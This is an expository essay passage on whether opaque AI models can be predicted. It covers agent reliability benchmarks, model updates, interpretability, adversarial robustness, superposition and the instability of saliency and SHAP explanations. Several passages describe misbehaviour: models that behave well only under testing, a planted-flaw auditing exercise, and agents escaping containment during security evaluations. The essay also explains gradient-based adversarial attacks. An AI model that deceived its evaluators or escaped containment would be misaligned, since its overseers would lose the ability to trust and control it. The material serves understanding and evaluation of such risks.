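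There is good evidence for the second premise, that a track record covers only conditions like the tested ones, but wider testing broadens the range of conditions that count as similar. Suppose the company tries the sealed version at 20 hospitals chosen at random, and it works well at all of them. The sample size for forecasting how it will do at another hospital is 20, however many photographs each hospital supplied. By the same reasoning as before, the company can be 95 percent confident that the software would fail at no more than about 14 percent of the hospitals from which the 20 were drawn. This guarantee is weak and doesn't cover patients who photograph their own skin with a phone, but it lets the company forecast how the software will do at untested hospitals even though nobody understands the model.

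### When people can see the mechanism

A model's behaviour can be hard to predict even when people can see how it works. Two of the examples in D'Amour and colleagues' paper show this with models simple enough for anyone to read. The argument from opacity is therefore too optimistic in implying that seeing how a model works would be enough to predict what it does.

One is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The number infected changes at the rate

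dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts therefore determine only that difference, and many pairs of values fit them equally well.

For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But the largest share of the population infected at one time, which in this model is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), is about 3 percent for the first pair and 58 percent for the second. The researchers found that such forecasts could differ by orders of magnitude depending on the fitting procedure's starting value of D. Epidemiologists narrow the range with outside information, such as how long patients carry the virus and how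 much people mix.

The other example, from medical genetics, is a set of 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye, mainly by adding up weighted genetic variants. Some variants usually occur together, so one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. All the models did about equally well on test data from the same mostly British population as the training data. Their results varied much more for people outside that population, and a model's rank on the first test poorly predicted its rank on the second (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

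In both examples people can work out exactly what the model will predict, but they can't work out whether the prediction will be right, because that depends on facts about the disease or the genes that aren't in the model or its training data. Reading the ruler version's rule was so useful only because doctors already knew that rulers don't cause cancer.

Seeing a model's mechanism isn't always enough to predict its outputs. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's thesis that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Both claims hold even when anyone can read the program's code. They don't show that any particular program is unpredictable, and a classifier that always stops after a fixed number of steps is easy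 enough to run.

In the more familiar case of the chess computer Deep Blue, the developers had designed how it searched for moves but couldn't predict every move it would choose. They could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy mentions a similar result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes are predictable at a coarser level even though their details can only be found by running them step by step. People may well be able to forecast a system's large-scale behaviour when they can't forecast its individual steps, whether the system is opaque or transparent.

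There is also reason to doubt the first premise, that forecasts come only from a track record or from knowledge of the mechanism. Knowing where the one-camera version's training photographs came from was enough to expect trouble. A defender of the argument could call this partial knowledge of the mechanism. But then people can have some knowledge of an opaque model's mechanism, and it no longer follows that they can't forecast anything.

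### Agents that vary from run to run

An AI agent uses a language model, a network that produces text, to plan and carry out a task with tools such as a web browser or a database. Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which always give the same answer for the same photograph, an agent often acts differently when it is given the same task again. Even running a copy of the agent beforehand may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

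To measure how much this matters, Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change a booking or get a refund. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

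Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also rephrased each set of instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing, and changed names and formats in the agents' tools and data. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the computers' arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

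They computed twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail; whether they use the same kinds of action; whether the actions come in the same order; whether the runs use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail; when names and formats change; when someone rephrases the instructions |
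| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate; whether its successes get higher confidence than its failures; a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules; how harmful the violations are |

An agent's score for whether its runs agree in outcome is (2p − 1)² on each task, where p is the share of its runs on that task that succeed. Its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or fails in all five, scores 1. Success in four of five gives (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and success in three of five gives 0.04.

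Two agents can therefore have the same accuracy and very different scores. Suppose one agent always succeeds on the same 80 of 100 tasks, and another succeeds on each task in four runs out of five. Both are right 80 percent of the time, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. After one round of tests, a company knows which tasks not to give the first agent, but it knows only how often the second will fail, not when. The formula doesn't reward competence, so an agent that fails every task also scores 1, for much the same reason that the always-benign version counts as robust.

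Every model had only low or modest consistency of outcome. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of time and computing varied considerably, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which would make their runs differ more.

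In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but rephrased instructions caused some of them trouble. This is strange, since a rephrased request would bother a person much less than a broken database. Performance dropped more on GAIA than on τ-bench, possibly because an airline request leads to only a few sensible actions, while a misread question can send an agent on a different search. The tests covered only some of the changes that agents encounter in use, so the good scores for broken tools and changed formats may overstate their robustness.

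The researchers use "predictability" in a narrower sense than usual. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, then compared its answers with the results. Suppose two agents each succeed on 7 of 10 tasks. One reports 70 percent confidence every time, which matches its success rate but doesn't show which tasks it failed. The other reports 95 percent when it has succeeded and 30 percent when it has failed. The Brier score reflects both how closely confidence matches the success rate and how well it separates successes from failures. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure), which gives 0.79 for the first agent and 0.97 for the second.

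Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than earlier models' did, and Anthropic's Claude models did best, but every agent was overconfident on τ-bench. Models improved less at separating their failures from their successes by giving the failures lower confidence. They got somewhat better at this on τ-bench, but for most models, discarding low-confidence results would have worked about as well as discarding results at random. On GAIA, the confidence scores were modestly useful for this purpose, but recent models were no better than earlier ones, and a few were worse.

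These two faults don't matter equally to an outsider who wants to forecast failures. If an agent regularly reports 90 percent confidence and is right 55 percent of the time, anyone with its track record can correct for this. No such correction will help if the agent reports the same confidence when it succeeds as when it fails. So an agent can do poorly on part of this measure and still be fairly predictable to people who have watched it long enough.

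The newest models broke fewer of the rules set for them. Most violations on τ-bench were wrong charges or refunds, and serious ones were rare. But another language model judged the violations, and it also makes mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score, which is the mean of the other three groups, because an average can hide a rare disaster. That score rose only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

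The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks, each with a single way of connecting the model to its tools, are a narrow sample. The study also offers only indirect evidence about opacity, because it didn't compare agents that people understand with agents they don't. All twelve measures came from what the agents did and reported, so the study does show how much outsiders can learn without examining a model's internals, including that these agents are hard to predict.

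Rabanser and colleagues also point out an obstacle to the kind of calculation that the rule of three makes possible. The engineering definition of reliability assumes an agreed definition of failure and known operating conditions, and neither yet exists for agents. It isn't clear what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. Agents may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Pan and colleagues cite cyber-security evaluations in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

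### When an update changes the model

A track record also belongs to a particular version of a system. According to Pan and colleagues, a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence may no longer apply when anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the workflow around it. On a strict reading, the company has to restart the count if it retrains the sealed version after its 3,000 clean runs. The experiments with random seeds suggest that this strictness is justified, because retraining on the same photographs could leave the test score unchanged and still change what happens at a clinic with another camera.

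An update can make software more accurate but harder for its users to predict. Suppose the one-camera version makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs, and an update corrects 30 of them but introduces 20 new ones, so the total falls to 40. A doctor who has learned over several years where the software goes wrong will now be suspicious of 30 right answers, and may accept 20 wrong ones of a kind the software used to get right.

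*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) is named after a term for cases where even experts can't say why, in general, the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. They argue that users often rely on a system because of what they have learned about it over time, and that an update can invalidate that knowledge without their noticing. The information users need may not exist, or it may be in technical documents that a doctor has no chance to read during a shift. Ferrario and Hatherley also mention briefly that two copies of the same system can come to behave differently if sites update them on different schedules. A record that combined results from both sites would then not describe either copy very well.

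Ferrario and Hatherley want developers to set thresholds and tell each group of users about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. If developers announced every change, users would soon stop reading. The AI Act requires a new assessment when a change to a high-risk system was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects compliance or the system's purpose. Many smaller changes don't require a new assessment but still alter what a doctor should expect. Developers can also constrain updates so that behaviour stays the same where users most depend on it. Freezing the software altogether isn't a good answer, because patients and cameras would still change.

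Ferrario and Hatherley say that users need to understand an update well enough to recognise what matters about it and act accordingly. This doesn't require a complete understanding of the network. For example, it might be enough to tell users, "We added photographs from a second camera, and the software now flags more pale lesions." So users can understand a model's updates well even if the model is opaque.

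### What looking inside could add

Amodei's version of the argument is strongest for deception. If a model behaved well only when it was being tested, putting it into use would remove the condition its good behaviour depended on, so 3,000 clean test runs, or even 3 million, would put no limit on its failure rate in use. He compares judging such a model by its outward behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which might tell you something but would be unreliable.

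His remedy is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network. He hopes it will one day provide something like a brain scan that can detect a tendency to deceive. As early evidence, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. He also reports that researchers at Anthropic identified over 30 million concepts in one of its earlier models, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, so at least 97 percent may still be missing. In 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would be able to diagnose problems reliably, even in very advanced models, within five to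 ten years.

Others in the field have become more pessimistic, including one of its founding figures, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Introducing an interview with him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. There are good reasons for this pessimism. Researchers have no known correct explanation of a network to check their own against, and their tools leave part of its behaviour unexplained. It is also much easier to find a mechanism for deception than to show that there isn't one, since a search may miss it. If Nanda is right, examining a model's internals won't guarantee how it will behave any more than testing does.

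Inspection could still improve forecasts if it fails in different cases from testing. Suppose tests miss 10 percent of dangerous models and inspection misses 30 percent. If the misses are independent, both methods miss only 3 percent of dangerous models. If the dangerous models that tests miss are also the hardest to interpret, the figure could be as high as 10 percent, in which case inspection would add nothing.

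## Are robust models easier to explain?

By 2019, several research groups had noticed that image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a model, were also easier to explain. Pictures of what influenced these classifiers' answers showed recognisable parts of the object, while the same pictures for ordinary networks looked more like static. This is the best-studied technical link between robustness and explainability.

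### How tiny changes add up

Suppose the lesion software were a linear classifier that, like the perceptron, gives each pixel value xᵢ a weight wᵢ and answers "malignant" if the weighted sum, its score, is above zero. An attacker may change each pixel by at most e. Raising pixel i by e shifts the score by e·wᵢ, so to raise the score as far as possible, the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative one. All the shifts then point the same way, and the total is

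e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), every weight has size 0.01, and e = 0.01. Changing one pixel by e can shift the score by only 0.0001, but changing all of them can shift it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. Nobody would see the difference, yet the attacker could turn a "malignant" score of 0.8 into a "benign" score of −0.2.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If a coin flip decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. So a classifier can work well with a noisy camera and still be easy to attack.

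Goodfellow and colleagues offered this explanation of adversarial examples in 2015. Deep networks aren't linear, and no fixed weight connects a pixel to the score, but the gradient does a similar job for any particular image. It is a list of numbers, one per pixel, that gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel alone changed slightly. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the loss L, which measures the network's error:

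x′ = x + e · sign(∂L/∂x).

The gradient changes as the image changes, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. It trims the total change whenever it exceeds the limit.

Adversarial training uses such attacks as lessons. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

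min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where y is the correct label. Engineers can't find the true worst case for a deep network, so they run a few steps of an attack on each training image and then train on the altered image with its correct label. As the network changes, they have to generate new attacks, which makes the method slow.

### What a saliency map shows

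A saliency map is a feature attribution that displays the gradient of the classifier's score as a picture, with one value for each pixel. The pixels that stand out are those where a small change would alter the score most. For a linear classifier, the map is just the weights, so it is the same for every photograph. An ordinary deep network tends to produce speckle that barely relates to the photograph, but after adversarial training the map often shows the outline of the object, such as a dog or a bird.

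In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues called this an unexpected benefit of robustness and suggested a reason for it. A network that withstands small changes to its input must have learned to use features that those changes don't disturb. People aren't misled by such changes either, so the network's features become more like the ones people use.

Adversarial training changes the network, so the same method of explanation produces a more recognisable map. The explanations have not become more accurate, because the gradient correctly measures how the score would respond to a tiny change in the input for both kinds of network. The speckled map may be an accurate picture of a network that really does respond to speckle.

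### Resemblance and distance to the boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) were the first to try to express this observation mathematically, in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They measured a network's robustness on an image by the image's distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

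Take a linear classifier with no bias term (a constant added to the score), so that the score is ⟨x, z⟩ = x₁z₁ + … + xₙzₙ, where z is the list of weights. To flip the answer, an attacker has to cancel the score. The most efficient change points straight along z, and a change of length d in that direction moves the score by d‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The distance to the boundary is therefore

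ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖.

Etmann and colleagues then defined the alignment between an image and its saliency map as

α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖,

where Ψ is the score and ∇Ψ its gradient. For this classifier the gradient is z, so α(x) and ρ(x) are the same number. Both equal the length of x times |cos δ|, where δ is the angle between the image and the map, and both are largest when the map is a scaled copy of the image.

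For example, an image with two pixels of 0.6 and 0.8 has length 1. If the weights are (1, 0), the map highlights only the first pixel, and the boundary is 0.6 away. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8), the map matches the image exactly, and the boundary is 1 away, the greatest possible distance.

The equality no longer holds when the model has a bias term. Adding a bias of −0.9 in the second case lowers the score from 1 to 0.1. The boundary is then only 0.1 away, but the map still matches the image perfectly.

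Deep networks have this problem and two more. A typical network is linear within a small region around an image, where its score is ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩ plus a constant that comes from all its bias terms. This constant can weaken the link, just as −0.9 did. The nearest boundary may also lie outside that region, where the gradient is different. With many classes, the distance to the boundary depends on the gap between the top score and its closest rival, but the usual map shows the gradient of the top score alone.

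Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They added a penalty on steep gradients to the loss and varied the penalty's strength, rather than using adversarial training. On both datasets, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment, although on MNIST the alignment eventually levelled off.

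Within a single network, the MNIST digits with the best-aligned maps were also the hardest to attack, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation between alignment and robustness. If the lesion software behaved like the ImageNet networks, a doctor could not use the clarity of the map for one patient's photograph to judge how easily a small change could overturn that answer. Etmann and colleagues concluded that alignment and robustness are more closely linked when a network is more nearly linear around an image, and any network accurate enough for ImageNet has to be very non-linear.

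They also warned against equating alignment with interpretability. In MNIST the background is black, with pixel values of zero. Part of what makes a 3 a 3 is that the strokes that would turn it into an 8 are missing. A map that marks those missing strokes as important is a better explanation but has lower alignment, because the zero pixels add nothing to ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩ while their gradient values still increase the length of the gradient in the denominator.

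### Training for clear maps

If robustness produces clearer maps, training a network to have clear maps might make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave each training image a target map t and trained the network to minimise

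classification loss − λ₁ cos(g, t) + λ₂‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the correct class's score. The second term rewards a gradient that points the same way as the target, and the third rewards a small gradient. The target maps came from a network that had already gone through adversarial training. Noack and colleagues smoothed them by averaging the maps for 50 noisy copies of each image, then removed the faint values.

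On CIFAR-10, with an attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 of its 255 levels, they got these results:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Penalty on large gradients, no target maps | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Target maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Target maps from a robust network, pixels scrambled | 85.7% | 29.2% |
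| Target maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Training for clear maps made the network much more robust, though less so than adversarial training. Training for scrambled maps, which nobody could interpret, achieved more than half of that gain, presumably because the method also shrinks the gradients. Intact maps added about 17 percentage points over scrambled ones, but only about 5 under an attack that limited the total length of the change. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, the scores were 9 percent for ordinary training, 54 for scrambled maps, 67 for intact maps and 73 for adversarial training.

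Noack and colleagues also scrambled from 10 to 100 percent of the pixels in the MNIST maps. The more pixels they scrambled, the less robust the network became, even though its gradients also got smaller, which should have made it more robust. This is good evidence that the pattern itself matters.

It is weaker evidence that interpretability matters. The useful maps all came from a robust network, so they showed which pixels a robust network relies on, and the new network may have copied that. Maps from an ordinary network did no better than scrambled ones, even after smoothing. Noack and colleagues reply that copying doesn't fully explain the result, because smoothed maps worked better than raw ones from the same robust network (46.6 against 39.9 percent in the test above). But they judged by eye which maps were more interpretable, and smoothing could help for other reasons. They don't offer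 the method as a practical defence, since it requires a robust network to begin with.

### Fragile features

Researchers disagree about why robustness and clear maps go together. The best-known explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features, and an attacker can reverse them with tiny changes to the image.

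In one experiment, researchers altered images slightly so that a network gave a particular wrong answer, then labelled each image with that answer. A person would see a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that really do occur with cats. On this account, adversarial training makes such fragile features useless to the network, which then relies on features that people can recognise in a saliency map.

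Some researchers doubt that the fragile features are so alien. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many may be small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, since truly useful features should be enough on their own for learning good representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than these features. If so, fragile features explain only some attacks.

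### Staying close to real images

Very few arrangements of coloured pixels look like photographs. Mathematicians picture the realistic images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains the clear maps by robustness off this surface, which means that a model's score changes much less when noise pushes an image off the surface than when noise moves the image along it.

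They proved that, for very small noise, this property is equivalent to having gradients that lie along the surface. This is because small random noise changes the score by an amount whose average square is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and the off-surface part of the noise contributes in proportion to the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part. If the gradient has a part of length 3 along the surface and a part of length 4 pointing off it, then 16/25, or 64 percent, of the noise's effect comes from unrealistic directions. If training shrinks the off-surface part to 1, the share drops to 1/10, and the map consists mostly of changes that could occur in a real photograph.

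But defences such as adversarial training penalise sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why the off-surface part should shrink more. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the network must also classify its training images, which all lie on the surface. It needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell them apart, but sensitivity off the surface doesn't help it do so.

They also distinguish the signal, the parts of an image that carry information about the label, from the distractor, such as an unrelated background. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie along the signal alone. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that gradients look sensible to people exactly when they lie along the signal alone. In support, they found that networks made robust by several methods were more robust off the surface than along it, and that this was associated with more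 natural-looking gradients. They measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with those of image-generating models, which is more objective than judging by eye but isn't a test with people.

### Features that share neurons

The newest explanation involves superposition. A network may need to represent far more features than a layer has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, called a direction, and letting the directions overlap. This works well because most features are absent from most images, so the overlaps rarely matter. But it also makes networks hard to interpret, since a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

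An attacker can exploit the overlaps. Suppose the direction for "irregular border" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 100 other features. Increasing each of those features by 0.1 raises the reading for "irregular border" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, although the border hasn't changed. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, with hidden features in place of pixels. If superposition made models both vulnerable and hard to interpret, reducing it would help with both problems.

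In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link between superposition and robustness in toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the models easier to attack, while adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody can directly adjust superposition in a real network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second network, a sparse autoencoder, could separate ResNet18's activity into individual features. It did this better for the more robust versions, which suggests that they had less superposition.

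Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a synthetic task in which they could calculate the best possible attack from the overlaps between the network's representations of different classes. A standard algorithm found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated one (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the network had enough room to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. In image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, the overlaps between classes also predicted the pattern of successful attacks, but less well as the layer got wider. On CIFAR-10, the correlation dropped from 0.89 with two neurons to 0.16 with ten.

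They conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. That seems right, because an attacker can fool a linear classifier with 10,000 input pixels even though it has no hidden features to pack together.

Superposition and fragile features may be related. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave toy models 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. After adversarial training, the models had dropped exactly the 70 faint features, so they had fewer features to represent. But the settings made this outcome likely, because the attacker could make a change of total size about 1, easily enough to overwhelm a faint feature, which never exceeded 0.2. The fragile features in real photographs may be harder to separate from the rest.

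The main evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many features a layer represents. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. Four equally active features in two neurons give F = 4 and a degree of 2.

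Adversarial training sometimes lowered the number of features and sometimes raised it. In small networks distinguishing ten classes, the number fell by up to 60 percent. With only two classes, it as much as doubled. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many, and wider networks gained more. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while a network without it has to drop some of its existing features.

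This can be reconciled with Gorton and Lewis's result, because their ResNet18 was trained on the much harder ImageNet and may have had no spare capacity. But it means that less superposition can't be the only reason robust networks have clearer maps. Bereska and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that robust networks might instead replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features that are closer to human ones.

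### What robustness costs

Adversarial training is still the dominant defence, according to Gorton and Lewis, but it usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness and accuracy may be at odds. An invented example of diagnosis from skin photographs shows how this could happen even with perfect training. Suppose an irregular border gives the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time and no small change can hide it, while faint skin textures give the right diagnosis 99 percent of the time but can be reversed by an attacker. A classifier that uses the textures is 99 percent accurate on ordinary photographs and 1 percent accurate under attack, while one that uses the border is 90 percent accurate in both cases. Training on more photographs wouldn't remove this trade-off, because the more accurate clue would still be the one an attacker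 can reverse.

In Noack and colleagues' experiments, the loss of accuracy from adversarial training depended on the task and on the strength of the attacks used in training. On MNIST, training with the weaker attacks lowered accuracy only from 99.5 to 99.4 percent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95 to 90 percent with weak attacks and to 76 percent with strong ones. If the accuracy of lesion software also fell from 95 to 76 percent, it would make 240 mistakes in 1,000 photographs instead of 50. A clinic with little reason to fear attackers would be foolish to accept those extra mistakes in exchange for clearer maps.

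Whether the trade-off between robustness and accuracy can be avoided depends partly on which explanation is right. Gorton and Lewis argue that it can't be if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, because superposition is what lets a network do the work of a much larger one. They also cite work that eases the tension with additional unlabelled data. Bereska and colleagues' results, however, suggest that a large enough network might become robust without giving up anything useful. In Srinivas and colleagues' theory, the best possible classifier is robust to changes that move an image off the surface of realistic images, so moderate robustness of this kind needn't conflict with accuracy, although they also identify a regime of excessive robustness.

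### How far the link extends

Adversarial training protects a network against small changes, but many failures in use have other causes. No invisible change can remove a ruler from a photograph, so training against such changes gives a network no reason to stop relying on rulers. By Srinivas and colleagues' definition, the ruler is even part of the signal at any hospital where it correlates with the diagnosis. An adversarially trained network that had learned this shortcut would probably produce a clear map with a ruler in it, which would expose the problem, as the ruler version's rule did, but not fix it.

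A clear map doesn't always mean the explanation is good, either. Srinivas and colleagues note that researchers who judged explanation methods by how their maps looked ended up with some methods whose striking maps don't depend on the model's behaviour. The plain gradient does depend on it, but shows only how the model responds to tiny changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the whole lesion were a different colour.

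The evidence also comes almost entirely from image classifiers, and it may not carry over to language models. An attacker can darken a pixel by 1 percent, but words don't vary by degrees, so a "small change" to text has to mean something else, such as a different phrasing. Still, we have some reason to expect similar mechanisms in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 pieces of text, so the directions for those pieces have to overlap. Bereska and colleagues found superposition in a small language model, Pythia-70M, but ran their adversarial tests only on images, so their results don't show whether training a language model to cope with rephrased instructions would also make it easier to understand. Such instructions caused trouble for the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

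## Are explanations of AI models themselves reliable?

If the company adds a post-hoc explanation to the sealed version, doctors have to rely on the explanation method as well as on the network. The method can fail even when the network works well. Its explanations may be unfaithful, meaning they misdescribe what the network did, or unstable, meaning they change a lot when the input changes slightly. Most of the evidence about these failures concerns feature attributions.

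### Dividing up an output

SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, is based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the input's features, and the winnings are the change in the model's output.

Suppose a simple model estimates the probability that a lesion is malignant from two features, an irregular border (A) and uneven colour (B). Its output is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A patient's lesion has both features, and the doctor wants to know how much each contributed to the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The answer depends on which feature we add first, so the method averages over both orders:

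| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3, which add up to the whole change of 0.8. With more features, the value of feature j is the average, over every possible order, of

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S),

where S is the set of features that come before j in that order and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. Twenty features form about a million such sets, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample.

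A model that expects a border can't run without one, so an explanation method has to define what "absent" means. SHAP typically fills in the missing features with values from other cases, known as the baseline, and averages the outputs. Integrated gradients, another popular method, often uses a black image as its baseline. It turns that image into the real photograph in small steps, and multiplies each pixel's average gradient along the way by the total change in that pixel.

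A Shapley value doesn't record how features interact. Another model with outputs of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 for the same four cases would have the same Shapley values, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. But if this patient's lesion had an even colour, the original model's output would fall by 0.4 and the other model's by only 0.3. The attribution is correct for both models, but the doctor can't tell from it what either would do with a slightly different lesion.

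### Small changes, different explanations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the stability of explanations by looking for tiny changes to a photograph that would leave the network's answer the same but alter the attribution as much as possible. They tried this on three attribution methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, with 512 photographs that a standard network classified correctly.

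The attacks worked on all three methods, though integrated gradients was the most robust. In one photograph, an attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above a truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Even random noise of the same size left fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. But unlike the deliberate attacks, random noise didn't much change the overall shape of the maps, so a person looking at them might not notice the difference.

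Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked a method that explains an answer by listing the training images that influenced it most. After they attacked a photograph of a sunflower, the network was even more confident that the photograph showed a sunflower, but the training images listed as most influential were now pink and red roses.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network itself is fragile, rather than the methods used to explain it. For example, a model's score might be the larger of two numbers, one for the border and one for the colour. If the border scores 0.51 and the colour 0.50, a small change in the border score alters the output but a small change in the colour score doesn't, so the gradient assigns all the importance to the border. If the colour score then rises to 0.52, all the importance moves to the colour, although the output has risen by only 0.01. Both explanations are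 correct. Deep networks have a great many such switching points, while a linear model has none.

The changes to an input that most disturb an explanation can also be in a quite different direction from those that most disturb the answer. Making a network's answers robust therefore doesn't guarantee robust explanations, even if it often produces clearer saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest training networks to be more linear, which might protect the explanations directly.

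Explanations can change for more mundane reasons too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of recording a continuous feature, such as age, in bands instead of exact values. The model stayed the same, and its predicted class changed in at most 5.8 percent of cases. But in 45 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP attribution for age changed greatly while the predicted class did not change. LIME's attributions shifted less relative to their own noise, partly because they were noisier to begin with. LIME samples at random, and it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs on the same case. People can also manipulate a model or its inputs to make the explanations misleading.

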